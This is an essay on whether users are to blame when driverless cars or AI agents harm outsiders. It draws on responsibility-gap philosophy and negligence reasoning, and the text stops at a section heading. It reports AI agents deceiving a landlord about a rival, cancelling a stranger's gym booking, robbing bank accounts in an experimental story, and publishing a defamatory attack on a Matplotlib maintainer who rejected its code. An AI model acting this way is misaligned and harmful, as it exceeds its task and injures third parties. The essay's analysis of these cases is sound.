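# The moral position of users when an AI harms others on their behalf

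## The passive occupant and three cases

Driverless cars and AI agents act for people who are not steering them. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites, email and other software, for example to book classes or answer letters for its user. Occasionally such a system harms an outsider while serving its user. The user's moral position is then hard to describe, because the user chose to hand over the task and usually gained from the result, but did not choose the harm. Moral philosophy has concepts for blame, complicity and the duty to make amends, but philosophers developed most of them for cases in which people act directly or through other people.

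### Three cases

In the car case, a woman orders a driverless taxi and types in a destination. A heavy obstacle falls onto the road ahead, too close for the car to stop. The car swerves onto the pavement, which saves her and injures a pedestrian. The case is adapted from *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018), in which five passengers will die unless the car swerves and kills one pedestrian. Many writers treat such crashes as versions of the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Nyholm objects that readers of the puzzle are supposed to set responsibility aside, although it is one of the central questions in real traffic.

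The passenger told the car where to go and nothing else. She knew that cars sometimes crash, and could have guessed that the maker had programmed some response to an unavoidable collision, but she did not know what it was. Once the obstacle fell, she could do nothing. As Nyholm notes, human reactions are often too slow for the car to hand back control in an emergency. She could have prevented the injury only by declining the ride. She also benefited from the car's response, which kept her safe and may have saved her life.

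The rental case involves no physical danger. A man gives an AI agent his payslips and access to his email, and tells it to secure a particular flat. The agent falsely tells the landlord that a rival applicant owes months of rent elsewhere, and the rival loses the flat to the man. He knew that other people had applied, but not that the agent would write about them. He could have told it not to mention other applicants, or to show him each message before sending it, but he did neither. He could also have read his sent mail at any time.

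That case is invented, but ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, reported something close to it in August 2026. A man called Andrew was using OpenClaw, open-source agent software, to book gym classes. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. Andrew told the agent to reverse the change. It could not, because the gym's software let a user cancel a stranger's place but not restore it.

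Accounts differ on what Andrew had asked for by then. The Next Web reports that the cancellation came before he asked about moving up the list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* put his request first. The order matters a good deal because asking to jump a queue, unlike asking only for a class, directs the agent at the people ahead. The security researcher Florian Roth criticized Andrew on roughly these grounds, since the gym offered no legitimate way to move him to the top.

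The money case comes from a psychology experiment. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system breaks into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions. Brown never mentions banks or crime. In another version he orders the break-in himself, which mostly removes the puzzle about his responsibility, because he is then using the AI to steal.

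The original story leaves some details open. Suppose that Brown had no idea the system could rob a bank, that he could have watched it work or told it to stay within the law, and that some of the stolen money reached his account before anyone noticed.

### Passengers, agents' users and the four positions

All three people are passive occupants, meaning that an AI acts for their benefit while they are not directing it. Each chose to delegate and gained from it, but none carried out the act that did the damage. The pedestrian, the rival applicant and the bank's clients are third parties, who bear the harm but are outside the relation between user and AI. A harmful tradeoff is a choice by the AI that benefits the user but harms a third party, whether it is made in half a second on the road or over an afternoon of emails.

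Unlike a taxi passenger, the user of an agent can word the instruction to narrow what the agent may do, and can supervise its actions. The journalist Graham Barlow, quoted by The Next Web, now ends every prompt with a line that limits the agent to an ordinary user's options and forbids irreversible actions without permission. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review, approve and monitor what they do. An agent also tends to leave a record, but this can show the user a harm when it is too late to prevent it. Andrew learned of the cancellation from the agent's message, by which time the stranger had already lost the place.

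The passenger shares the physical danger, since a crash can kill people inside or outside the car. Nyholm describes a man who died in 2016 when his Tesla, running in "autopilot" mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and a woman who died in 2018 when an Uber test vehicle hit her in Tempe, Arizona. The man in the rental case risked only a longer search for somewhere to live, and it would be odd if his gain excused him as much as the passenger's gain excused her. The passenger is also at the scene, where she can see the pedestrian and call an ambulance. Andrew saw the person his agent removed as a long string of characters, and nobody seems to have told that person what happened.

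The word "user" covers at least four positions, and they bring different powers with them:

- An owner buys the machine, keeps it in repair and may choose its settings. Nyholm reports proposals to let people choose their car's "ethics settings", including how strongly it should favour them in a crash, and observes that such a choice might make owners easier to hold responsible.
- A hirer pays for a ride or a subscription and sets the task, but takes the machine as it comes.
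- A supervisor has taken on the job of watching the machine and stepping in.
- A mere rider does none of this: a friend in the back seat, say, or a flatmate who moves into a flat that someone else's agent secured.

One person can hold several of these positions and can move between them without noticing. The taxi passenger is a hirer. So is the man in the rental case, but anyone who follows the Australian advice on approving and monitoring an agent also becomes its supervisor. Whether the man should have followed that advice is a separate question from whether he did.

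### Moral standing

A person's moral standing towards a harm is whether they are to blame for it, complicit in it, involved in it without fault, or wronged by it. The phrase has two other uses in philosophy. Some writers use it for what most now call moral status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Nobody doubts that the passenger and Henry Brown have moral status.

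The other use concerns standing to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes this as the authority to blame someone, which a person can lack even when the target deserves blame. Hypocrisy is the usual example. Suppose the man in the rental case shrugs off the lie that won him the flat, and a year later another applicant's agent lies about him. He has been wronged, but many philosophers would say he has lost the authority to complain about it. Others doubt that such authority exists, and think the hypocrite just has more important things to attend to. Either way, his right to criticise other people is a separate question from his own moral standing towards the first lie.

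### Cause, answerability, blame and liability

Causing a harm is the weakest connection a user can have to it. *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect. The person caused it but may well deserve no blame. Much discussion of AI accidents covers only causes. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that in the gym case the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the gym's faulty software the vulnerability. That may describe the causes accurately, but it doesn't establish blame.

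A person is answerable for what happened if others can rightly ask them to explain it. A teacher whose pupil breaks an arm on a school trip is answerable to the parents, though the explanation may clear the teacher completely. The chapter *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* separates answerability from liability, and argues that the people who ask must therefore be ready to listen to the answer. Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) uses the term more narrowly, for one of three distinct kinds of responsibility, the one that concerns a person's judgments about what was worth doing. The plainer sense is enough here. The rival who lost the flat can fairly ring the user and ask why the landlord received that message, even before anyone knows whether the user did wrong.

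Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an act or an omission, and a person can be blameworthy even when no harm results. An assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird instead of the target has killed no one but is still to blame. The same is true of a user who orders an agent to email a landlord a smear about a rival applicant, if the landlord never opens the email. The user doesn't owe the rival a flat, though, because the smear did the rival no harm.

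Liability, by contrast, means having to bear a loss or make amends, with or without blame. A guest who trips on a loose carpet and breaks a vase may owe the host an offer to replace it, though nobody thinks the guest behaved badly. Legal liability is one kind, and it is unsettled for AI agents. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that software is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. Delaney said those who might be liable in the gym case included the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and even the operator of the faulty booking system.

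### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually hold that a person must meet two conditions to deserve blame. The control condition limits blame to what was suitably within the person's control. The knowledge condition, often called the epistemic condition, limits it to what the person knew or should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the second with John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. If he made that mistake because he ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not fully excuse him.

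They disagree about how much John has to foresee. On a strict view, he is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that Mary might break an arm. On a looser view, believing that someone might get hurt is enough. Whether Brown is to blame in the money case depends almost entirely on which view is right. He did not foresee a bank robbery, and few people in his place would have, but it is much easier to suppose he had a vague thought that a powerful system left to make money fast might hurt somebody.

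Both conditions apply to outcomes as well as acts. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio states the principle that a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the person meets the knowledge condition. The three users controlled the decision to delegate but not the harmful act, so any blame must rest on that decision or on a later failure to watch the machine. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when neither the user nor anyone else can fairly be blamed.

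Some reject blame for outcomes altogether. Andrew Khoury argues that people are blameworthy only for the quality of what they will. If so, two flat-hunters who give their agents the same careless instruction are equally to blame, even if only one of the agents lies.

### Possible verdicts on the user

The verdicts on offer differ in how much they ask of the user:

- The user may be a wrongdoer in his own right, as Brown would be if he had guessed what the system might do and let it run.
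- The user may be an accomplice, someone who shares in another's wrong by contributing to it or joining in its purpose, though it is far from obvious that a machine can commit a wrong for anyone to share in.
- The user may be blameless but involved. The taxi passenger is the natural candidate, and she may feel what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the special regret of a person who caused a harm without being at fault.
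- The user may be a victim of the developer, who sold a product that did in the user's name something the user would never have done.
- The user may be uninvolved, as the friend in the back seat probably is.

If a user is uninvolved, none of the other verdicts apply, but those other verdicts can overlap. In one of Carro and Lagnado's later studies, the developer skips the security tests that could have revealed the danger, and Brown gives his instruction and then leaves the system unsupervised. The developer has wronged Brown, and Brown may also have been careless towards the bank's clients. A verdict can also change over time. If Brown was blameless when the system broke into the accounts, he stops being blameless once he learns where the money came from and decides to keep it.

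## Control, foresight and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias coined the term and argued that people cannot avoid such gaps as long as they use learning machines. Much of the later writing defends or disputes that argument.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. The person who operates a machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because the operator can learn from it how the machine will react. A candle has an unwritten manual that nearly everyone knows. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the unwritten manual doesn't cover explosions.

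A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so no manual can list its reactions. Matthias imagines a robot dog that varies its gait to save battery power, finds that galloping works best, and collides with a small child in the family's flat. The child's parents switched the dog on, but neither they nor the manufacturer taught it to gallop.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

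- People deserve blame for a harm only if they meet the control and knowledge conditions.
- The user of a learning machine lacks both control over the particular harmful act and knowledge of it.
- So do the people who made the machine.
- The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
- Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or it could accept the gap.

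His machines kept learning while in use, whereas the language model inside an AI agent usually stays fixed after release. Agents are hard to predict for other reasons. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, mention the opacity of large models, the randomness in their outputs and their complex interactions with other systems. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to agents, saying that users write the prompt but cannot predict what will follow, because the agent may make errors, pursue the wrong goal or pick up instructions that an outsider has planted in the material it reads.

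Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, the officer who sent it did not pick the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow holds that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons. The book chapter *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* attributes to both philosophers the view that nobody is responsible if a self-driving car hits someone.

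Sparrow's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim that no one is to blame. If officers ought not to send out such weapons, an officer who sends one anyway does wrong and deserves blame for sending it, even if not for its choice of target. Likewise, if there are tasks that nobody should hand to an agent, a user who hands one over deserves blame for doing so, even if not for how the agent carries it out.

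### Control over a risk

Blame surely requires some control, but it is much less clear that it requires control over the particular act. A man who drops bricks from a motorway bridge with his eyes shut controls the risk he creates, but not whether the bricks hit a car or which one they hit. Nobody would excuse him for lacking that further control.

One of Matthias's own examples supports this. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says, plausibly, that we would not hold the technician responsible. But suppose she had sent the vehicle into the storm at full speed for fun. She would have had no more control over the wheels, yet most people would blame her. The delay excuses her only if she was taking a reasonable risk.

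Philosophers use the term "tracing" for grounding blame for a later, uncontrolled outcome in an earlier choice that the person did control. The standard example is the drunk driver, who cannot steer properly when the crash happens but could have drunk less beforehand. Matthias allows for something like this in a footnote, where he writes that the manufacturer of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He sets this aside as a different point and adds that the manufacturer may have had no safe alternative to sell.

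A user can usually do the task without the AI, and that is the main point in judging the user's responsibility. The man in the rental case could have written his own emails. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson both argue more generally that people who deploy a machine they know to be unpredictable are responsible for what it does, because they could have kept it away from the task. Daniel Tigard and others object that refusing such machines becomes a worse policy as they grow more useful and, on average, safer. This objection is a fairly good defence of the taxi passenger. Nyholm notes that safety is the main selling point of self-driving cars, and if they are as safe as promised, the passenger would have put pedestrians in more danger by driving herself. The objection is a weaker defence of the man with the email agent, who was saving himself an evening's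 work.

Tracing can fail. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas describes a fifteen-year-old boy who sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem more popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off with casual cruelty. He may seem to blame for that, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen it. Tracing works only if the earlier choice was itself a poor one and the person could foresee at the time roughly where it might lead. With AI, the dispute is mostly about how precisely the user must have been able to foresee the harm.

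### Foreseeing a kind of harm

No user could have foreseen that an agent would tell a particular landlord that a particular applicant owed months of rent. But if blame required such exact foresight, people would hardly ever deserve it, even when no AI was involved. A boy who throws stones at passing trains can be blamed for injuring a passenger, even though he didn't foresee which passenger he would hit or what the injury would be.

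English and Scottish courts have long dealt with this problem in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords still found for the boy because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. This distinction between the kind of harm and the way it happens is as useful for assigning blame as for deciding legal liability.

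The kind of harm must not be defined too broadly either. Everybody knows that any machine might go wrong, and if that were enough, the taxi passenger would have foreseen the pedestrian's injury, and every passenger in a bus crash would have foreseen the harm it caused. A sensible test is whether the user knew enough to see what precaution to take. The man in the rental case knew that the agent would write to a landlord who was choosing between applicants, so he could see the point of reading the messages first without imagining the lie. The taxi passenger could imagine a crash, but the only precaution she could take was to stay at home.

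The money case is harder. If Brown thought of the system as a source of business ideas, then theft was a different kind of harm from any he had in mind. If he knew that it could act online by itself, it was not so different, since breaking rules is an obvious way to make money fast. (Whether he kept the instruction vague on purpose is another matter.)

Matthias himself gives a reason to think that users can foresee more than his argument allows. He explains that some systems learn by trial and error, which makes errors an unavoidable feature of them and not a defect. Anyone who knows this will expect errors. What users should know also changes as incidents are reported. After the gym incident was widely reported in August 2026, users who let an agent compete for a limited number of places found it harder to claim that they had never thought of harm to the other people in the queue.

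### Whether somebody must be to blame

Most philosophers accept that today's machines cannot deserve blame. Vallor and Vierkant say a responsible agent needs at least moral awareness, understanding and judgment, which they find these machines lack. They discuss one dissenter, Dane Gogoshin, who thinks it is enough that a machine can reliably behave according to moral norms. Vallor and Vierkant reply that we blame people partly to make them better moral agents, whereas engineers can improve a machine's behaviour without making it any kind of moral agent. If Gogoshin were right, there would be no responsibility gap, but this would not excuse the user, since a person who sends a reckless human assistant on an errand can share the blame.

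It is also not obvious why a responsibility gap should be alarming when a robot dog is involved, since many harms are nobody's fault. Matthias says of the Mars vehicle that society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that defenders of the gap have not made clear when it occurs or shown that it would be bad if it did. He answers both Sparrow's argument from just war and the more practical worry that people will behave worse if they can escape blame.

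Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to be attentive and skilful, and that their victims are less likely to receive compensation. These are reasons to give users better incentives, for example through liability rules. But they cannot show that a particular user deserves blame, just as the usefulness of speeding fines cannot show that a particular driver was speeding.

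### Machines as supervised collaborators

Sven Nyholm denies that driverless cars create a gap. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, sets out the view and objects to it. For Nyholm, a car that drives itself is still not acting independently. People set its goals, supervise it and can stop or update it, so the car is the junior partner in a collaboration and responsibility stays with the humans in charge. It remains to find out which humans, and Nyholm proposes five questions for that purpose. The car case and the rental case come out very differently:

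| Nyholm's question | Car case | Rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises or controls the machine? | The taxi company | The man, if anybody |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The passenger starts the trip; the company can withdraw the car | The man |
| Whose preferences does it follow in how it works? | The company's | The man's, within the developer's limits |
| Who is best placed to watch it? | The company, over many trips | The man, in his sent mail |
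| Who understands how it works? | The manufacturer's engineers | The developer's engineers, up to a point |

Nearly every answer in the car case suggests that the passenger is not responsible, while four of the five in the rental case suggest that the user is. The questions are therefore quite useful for comparing users, but they measure a person's position rather than their conduct, so a user who carefully read every message would get the same answers as one who read none.

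de Jong objects that the answers can point to several people at once. A driver sends the car to the grocery store, the company's software chooses the route, and the car crashes halfway, just by being in the wrong place at the wrong time. Driver and programmer each have their own goal and their own collaboration with the car, but they are not collaborating with each other. Even once we know who all the people are, de Jong says, it can remain unclear how to divide responsibility between them.

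This is a difficulty for insurers and courts, who have to divide a sum of money, but it matters less for blame. De Jong assumes that the shares of blame should add up to an appropriate total, but one person's blame doesn't shrink because someone else is also to blame. If two people push a stranger's car over a cliff, each is fully to blame, and neither would be more to blame for pushing it alone. So a developer's carelessness does not by itself reduce the user's blame. If the driver in de Jong's example did nothing careless by going shopping, the driver deserves no blame, however hard it is to work out who else does.

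John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where a robot causes harm and people want someone punished, but the robot is not a fit target and the programmer may not have been able to foresee what it would do. According to de Jong, Danaher thinks the problem begins as soon as a car can drive without human help, whether or not it learns. One proposal is to make a human commander answer for the machine's misdeeds, as officers do for soldiers. Danaher doubts that this would solve the problem, partly because it could impose more blame than the commander deserves.

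Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, drawing on Danaher, warn that when people's wish to blame someone is frustrated, they may look for a scapegoat. The user is an easy target because an agent's makers are numerous and distant, while the user is identifiable and gave the instruction. Anger at a user is therefore weak evidence that the user did wrong, whatever surveys find about whom people actually blame.

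### Other kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has treated several problems as one. They divide the gap into four:

- A culpability gap opens when AI makes harm so hard to predict or prevent that everyone has a legitimate excuse. This is Matthias's gap.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
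- A public accountability gap is the same trouble between public agencies and citizens.
- An active responsibility gap opens when people who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm with it.

They argue that the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies had already produced harms to which many people each contributed a little, which is known as the problem of many hands. In their example of automated driving, the driver depends on a carmaker, two software companies, a standards body, a traffic authority, a licensing agency, and data from other drivers. They also criticise both the "fatalists", including Matthias and Sparrow, who treat the gap as new and unsolvable, and the "deflationists", who dismiss it.

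Private users have little to do with public accountability, but the other three gaps need not all occur in the same case. Suppose the man in the rental case had read every message, and the agent had lied to the landlord through some channel he knew nothing about. He would not be culpable, but he would still have to tell his rival that he had no idea why the email sent on his behalf said what it did. The active responsibility gap concerns what users do beforehand, and is the one they can do most to close. A user who has never asked what an agent might do to other people has contributed to that gap even if nothing ever goes wrong.

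Vallor and Vierkant go further and argue that control and knowledge are a distraction, because people often lack both when they act themselves. Psychologists have found that hunger, stereotypes and mental shortcuts influence our decisions without our noticing, although some of these findings are disputed. We also often invent the reasons we give afterwards. Yet we still hold each other responsible. For example, a doctor who misses a diagnosis is responsible for it even if she cannot explain why she missed it.

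Vallor and Vierkant favour a theory on which blame is justified by its effects on the future, because resentment and shame teach people to act better. But this works only on someone who can feel these emotions. A machine cannot, and the people behind it are usually too many and too far from the victim for anyone's anger to affect them. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

This account is partly convincing, because it explains why victims are so dissatisfied when a company pays a fine and nobody in particular is sorry. It is less convincing about what a user deserves, because it replaces the question of whether the taxi passenger did anything wrong with the question of whether blaming her would improve her. Blame might make her a more thoughtful customer and still be unfair. Vallor and Vierkant also leave room for a milder demand. If I borrow a friend's car and a passing driver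 scrapes it while it is parked, I am not to blame, but I owe my friend an explanation and some help with the police report. The passenger plausibly owes the pedestrian something similar.

The responsibility gap is narrower for a personal agent than for a large system. One person set the agent up, gave it the task and benefited. That person can be ashamed, and can apologise if the victim can find them.

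### Where negligence begins: an example

Whether a decision to delegate was careless depends on how likely harm was, how bad it would have been, and how hard it would have been to prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The formula is also a reasonable first approximation to moral carelessness.

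All the numbers in this example are invented. Ana and Ben each tell an agent to secure a flat. Ana's agent is known to do serious harm to an outsider once in 10,000 such tasks, and Ben's once in 50. Serious harm here means a loss of £20,000 to the victim. Either user could prevent nine in ten of these harms by spending an hour, worth £30, reading the agent's messages before they go out.

| | Ana | Ben |
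|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected harm (chance × £20,000) | £2 | £400 |
| Expected harm that checking would prevent | £1.80 | £360 |
| Cost of checking | £30 | £30 |

Checking would take £30 of Ana's time and spare others £1.80 of expected harm, so she may skip it. Ben would be negligent to skip it, because £30 of his time would spare others £360. The threshold is the chance at which the two amounts are equal, which is 30 ÷ (0.9 × 20,000), or 1 in 600.

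Ben may have made a mistake earlier, when he picked his agent. If he could have had Ana's for an extra £10, switching would have prevented £398 of expected harm, more than checking does and for less money. If hers was not available, he could still use his own and check it, which would leave £40 of expected harm. Writing the emails himself would remove that harm but take, say, two hours longer than checking, at a cost of £60. By this reckoning, he may delegate as long as he checks.

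People who dislike weighing a stranger's home against a user's free hour, pound for pound, can give harm to others extra weight. If the victim's loss counts three times over, the highest acceptable rate becomes 1 in 1,800, and Ana's choice is still justified while Ben's is not. A more awkward problem is that real users seldom know the rate. If the developer publishes it and Ben didn't look, he has no excuse. If nobody has measured it, he has to guess, and a guess of 1 in 10,000 about untested software would be wishful thinking.

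The calculation also changes when a user delegates often. If Ana gives her agent ten such tasks a day for three years, the chance of at least one serious harm across the 10,950 tasks is about two in three. Spending an hour checking each task is still not worthwhile. But the total expected harm is now £21,900, so a standing instruction that takes a few minutes to write is worthwhile even if it prevents only one harm in a hundred. Graham Barlow's habitual line forbidding irreversible actions is a similarly quick precaution. Reading everything takes much longer, and users who try it tend to stop reading properly once the machine has been right for long enough.

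Matthias discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. Anticipating the demand for constant checking, he argues that requiring a specialist to verify each result would defeat the software's purpose, because nobody would need it if a specialist were there. That is fair for a remote clinic, but it is a poor excuse for Ben, because checking takes him an hour and the agent still saves him two.

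### Moral luck

Suppose Ana's neighbour, Carl, uses the same agent with the same instruction and takes the same care. Ana gets her flat and nobody is worse off, but Carl's agent lies and a rival loses a home. If we think worse of Carl than of Ana, we are judging him by something he did not control.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem moral luck in 1976. In Nagel's example, a lorry driver runs over a child who darts into the road. If the driver did nothing wrong, he will feel terrible but has nothing to blame himself for. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only for neglecting the brakes, even though the neglect would have been the same.

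Like the faultless driver, Carl was not negligent, and bad luck cannot make a reasonable decision unreasonable afterwards. But it does mean that the rival can ask him for an explanation and that, unlike Ana, he may have something to put right.

Luck is more troubling in Ben's case. Suppose Dan uses the same agent and also skips the checking, but his agent harms someone and Ben's does not. Khoury, who rejects blame for outcomes, would blame them equally. Courts and newspapers would treat them very differently. Michael Zimmerman's view keeps part of both reactions. Dan is to blame for more things, the lost flat as well as the carelessness, but he is no more to blame than Ben. This seems right, and it fits with tracing, since the earlier choice determines how much blame a user deserves and the outcome adds to what they are to blame for.

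A clean record is therefore a bad guide to a user's conduct. If Ben ran his agent ten times without checking, he would have about an 82 per cent chance of harming nobody, and after ten harmless runs he would probably feel that he had been careful.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change the agent submitted. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), the agent then researched him and posted an article accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

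In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives his reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions, and he had written up this task for beginners to practise on. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its article rather than his. In the third post, he reconstructs the timing from public records. The agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in.

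The agent's user, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously some days later. The AI Incident Database reproduces the post in which Shambaugh quotes the operator's account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software Andrew used in the gym case. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog often about its work. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" and admitted to giving very little guidance. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

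OpenClaw agents have a text file, SOUL.md, that describes their character. This agent's file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the advice "Don't stand down." The file also prohibited leaking private information and being an "asshole", and allowed everything else. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to revise it. The operator could not say when some of the more combative lines were added.

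Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5 per cent. He adds that the answer makes little difference to everyone else, because personal attacks have become easy to produce either way. The operator's moral standing, however, depends heavily on which is true. If the operator ordered the attack, there is no responsibility gap, because a person used a tool to defame someone.

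On the more likely account, the operator neither controlled the attack nor knew about it in advance, so by Matthias's argument the operator would not be responsible. But the operator had given the agent a public blog, told it to answer critics without asking first, and let it publish posts the operator had not read. The exact harm was new, and Shambaugh himself wrote that such behaviour had become possible only in the previous two weeks, with the release of OpenClaw. Still, harm of this kind was not hard to imagine, since the agent's whole task was to send code to strangers, many of whom would refuse it, and then write about the experience in public.

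The precaution would also have cost very little. With the same invented values as in Ana's and Ben's case, five minutes spent reading a post costs £2.50, which is worth it unless the chance of a seriously harmful post is below about 1 in 7,200. Nobody could have been confident that the risk was that low with software so new. According to the AI Incident Database, the operator had taken other precautions, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. Someone who does that expects that things may go wrong and has considered at least the harm to themselves.

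How careless the operator was depends partly on who wrote the file, and Shambaugh considers two possibilities. If the operator wrote the combative lines, he says, the attack was a predictable result of "negligence / apathy". If the agent added them itself, the case comes close to Matthias's robot dog, which also changed in use in a way nobody chose. The operator's fault would then be failing to read the changes, which is less serious but still hard to excuse in someone who called the project an experiment.

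In the six days after publication, the agent reported that people were reacting badly, and the operator replied that it should "act more professional". The agent kept running and the article stayed up, even after the agent had published an apology. Once the operator learned what the article said, both conditions for blame were met, so blame for this period doesn't have to be traced back to an earlier decision. Shambaugh suspects that the operator let the experiment continue out of curiosity.

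The operator was unlucky that the agent attacked someone. Anyone else who gave an agent a similar file and a blog, and did not read what it published, took the same risk and deserves much the same blame, even if their agent wrote only about bugs. The operator was also lucky that the target was Shambaugh, who was well prepared, because another victim might have lost a job. According to the third post, Shambaugh already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal information from data brokers' lists, and had time to publish a reply the same day.

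The operator's apology to Shambaugh, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The operator has never given a name, so Shambaugh has nobody to confront. The vulnerability gap that Vallor and Vierkant find in large organisations therefore appears here too, though only one person is behind the machine. Shambaugh had asked to see the history of the SOUL.md file, which might have shown who wrote what. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator instead deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, leaving its internal files "unrecoverable".

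## Automation bias and the duty to supervise

Reading an agent's messages before it sends them prevents harm only if the reader notices when one is wrong. The same is true of watching the road in a self-driving car. People are often bad at this kind of checking. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking, either by following its output or by missing what it fails to flag. If nearly everyone would have missed the harm, it seems unfair to blame the user who happened to be in charge.

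### Errors of omission and commission

A person makes an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning of it. They make an error of commission when they do what the machine recommends without checking, or despite evidence that it is wrong. The man in the rental case would have made an error of omission if he had looked through his sent mail and missed the lie about his rival because nothing marked it as doubtful. He would have made an error of commission if the agent had shown him the message first and recommended sending it, and he had clicked "yes" without reading it.

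The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the founding experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students each spent about an hour on a simulated flight. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges could not.

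The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. So it can be reasonable to use a machine even if it makes its user worse at watching for problems.

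Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question afterwards, so they may have been explaining their own mistakes.

A second experiment tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 3.31, and those taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59. Only the teaching reliably reduced the number of wrong instructions followed. Ordering students to check, adding a second crew member and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no reliable effect. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission.

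### Accountability and attention

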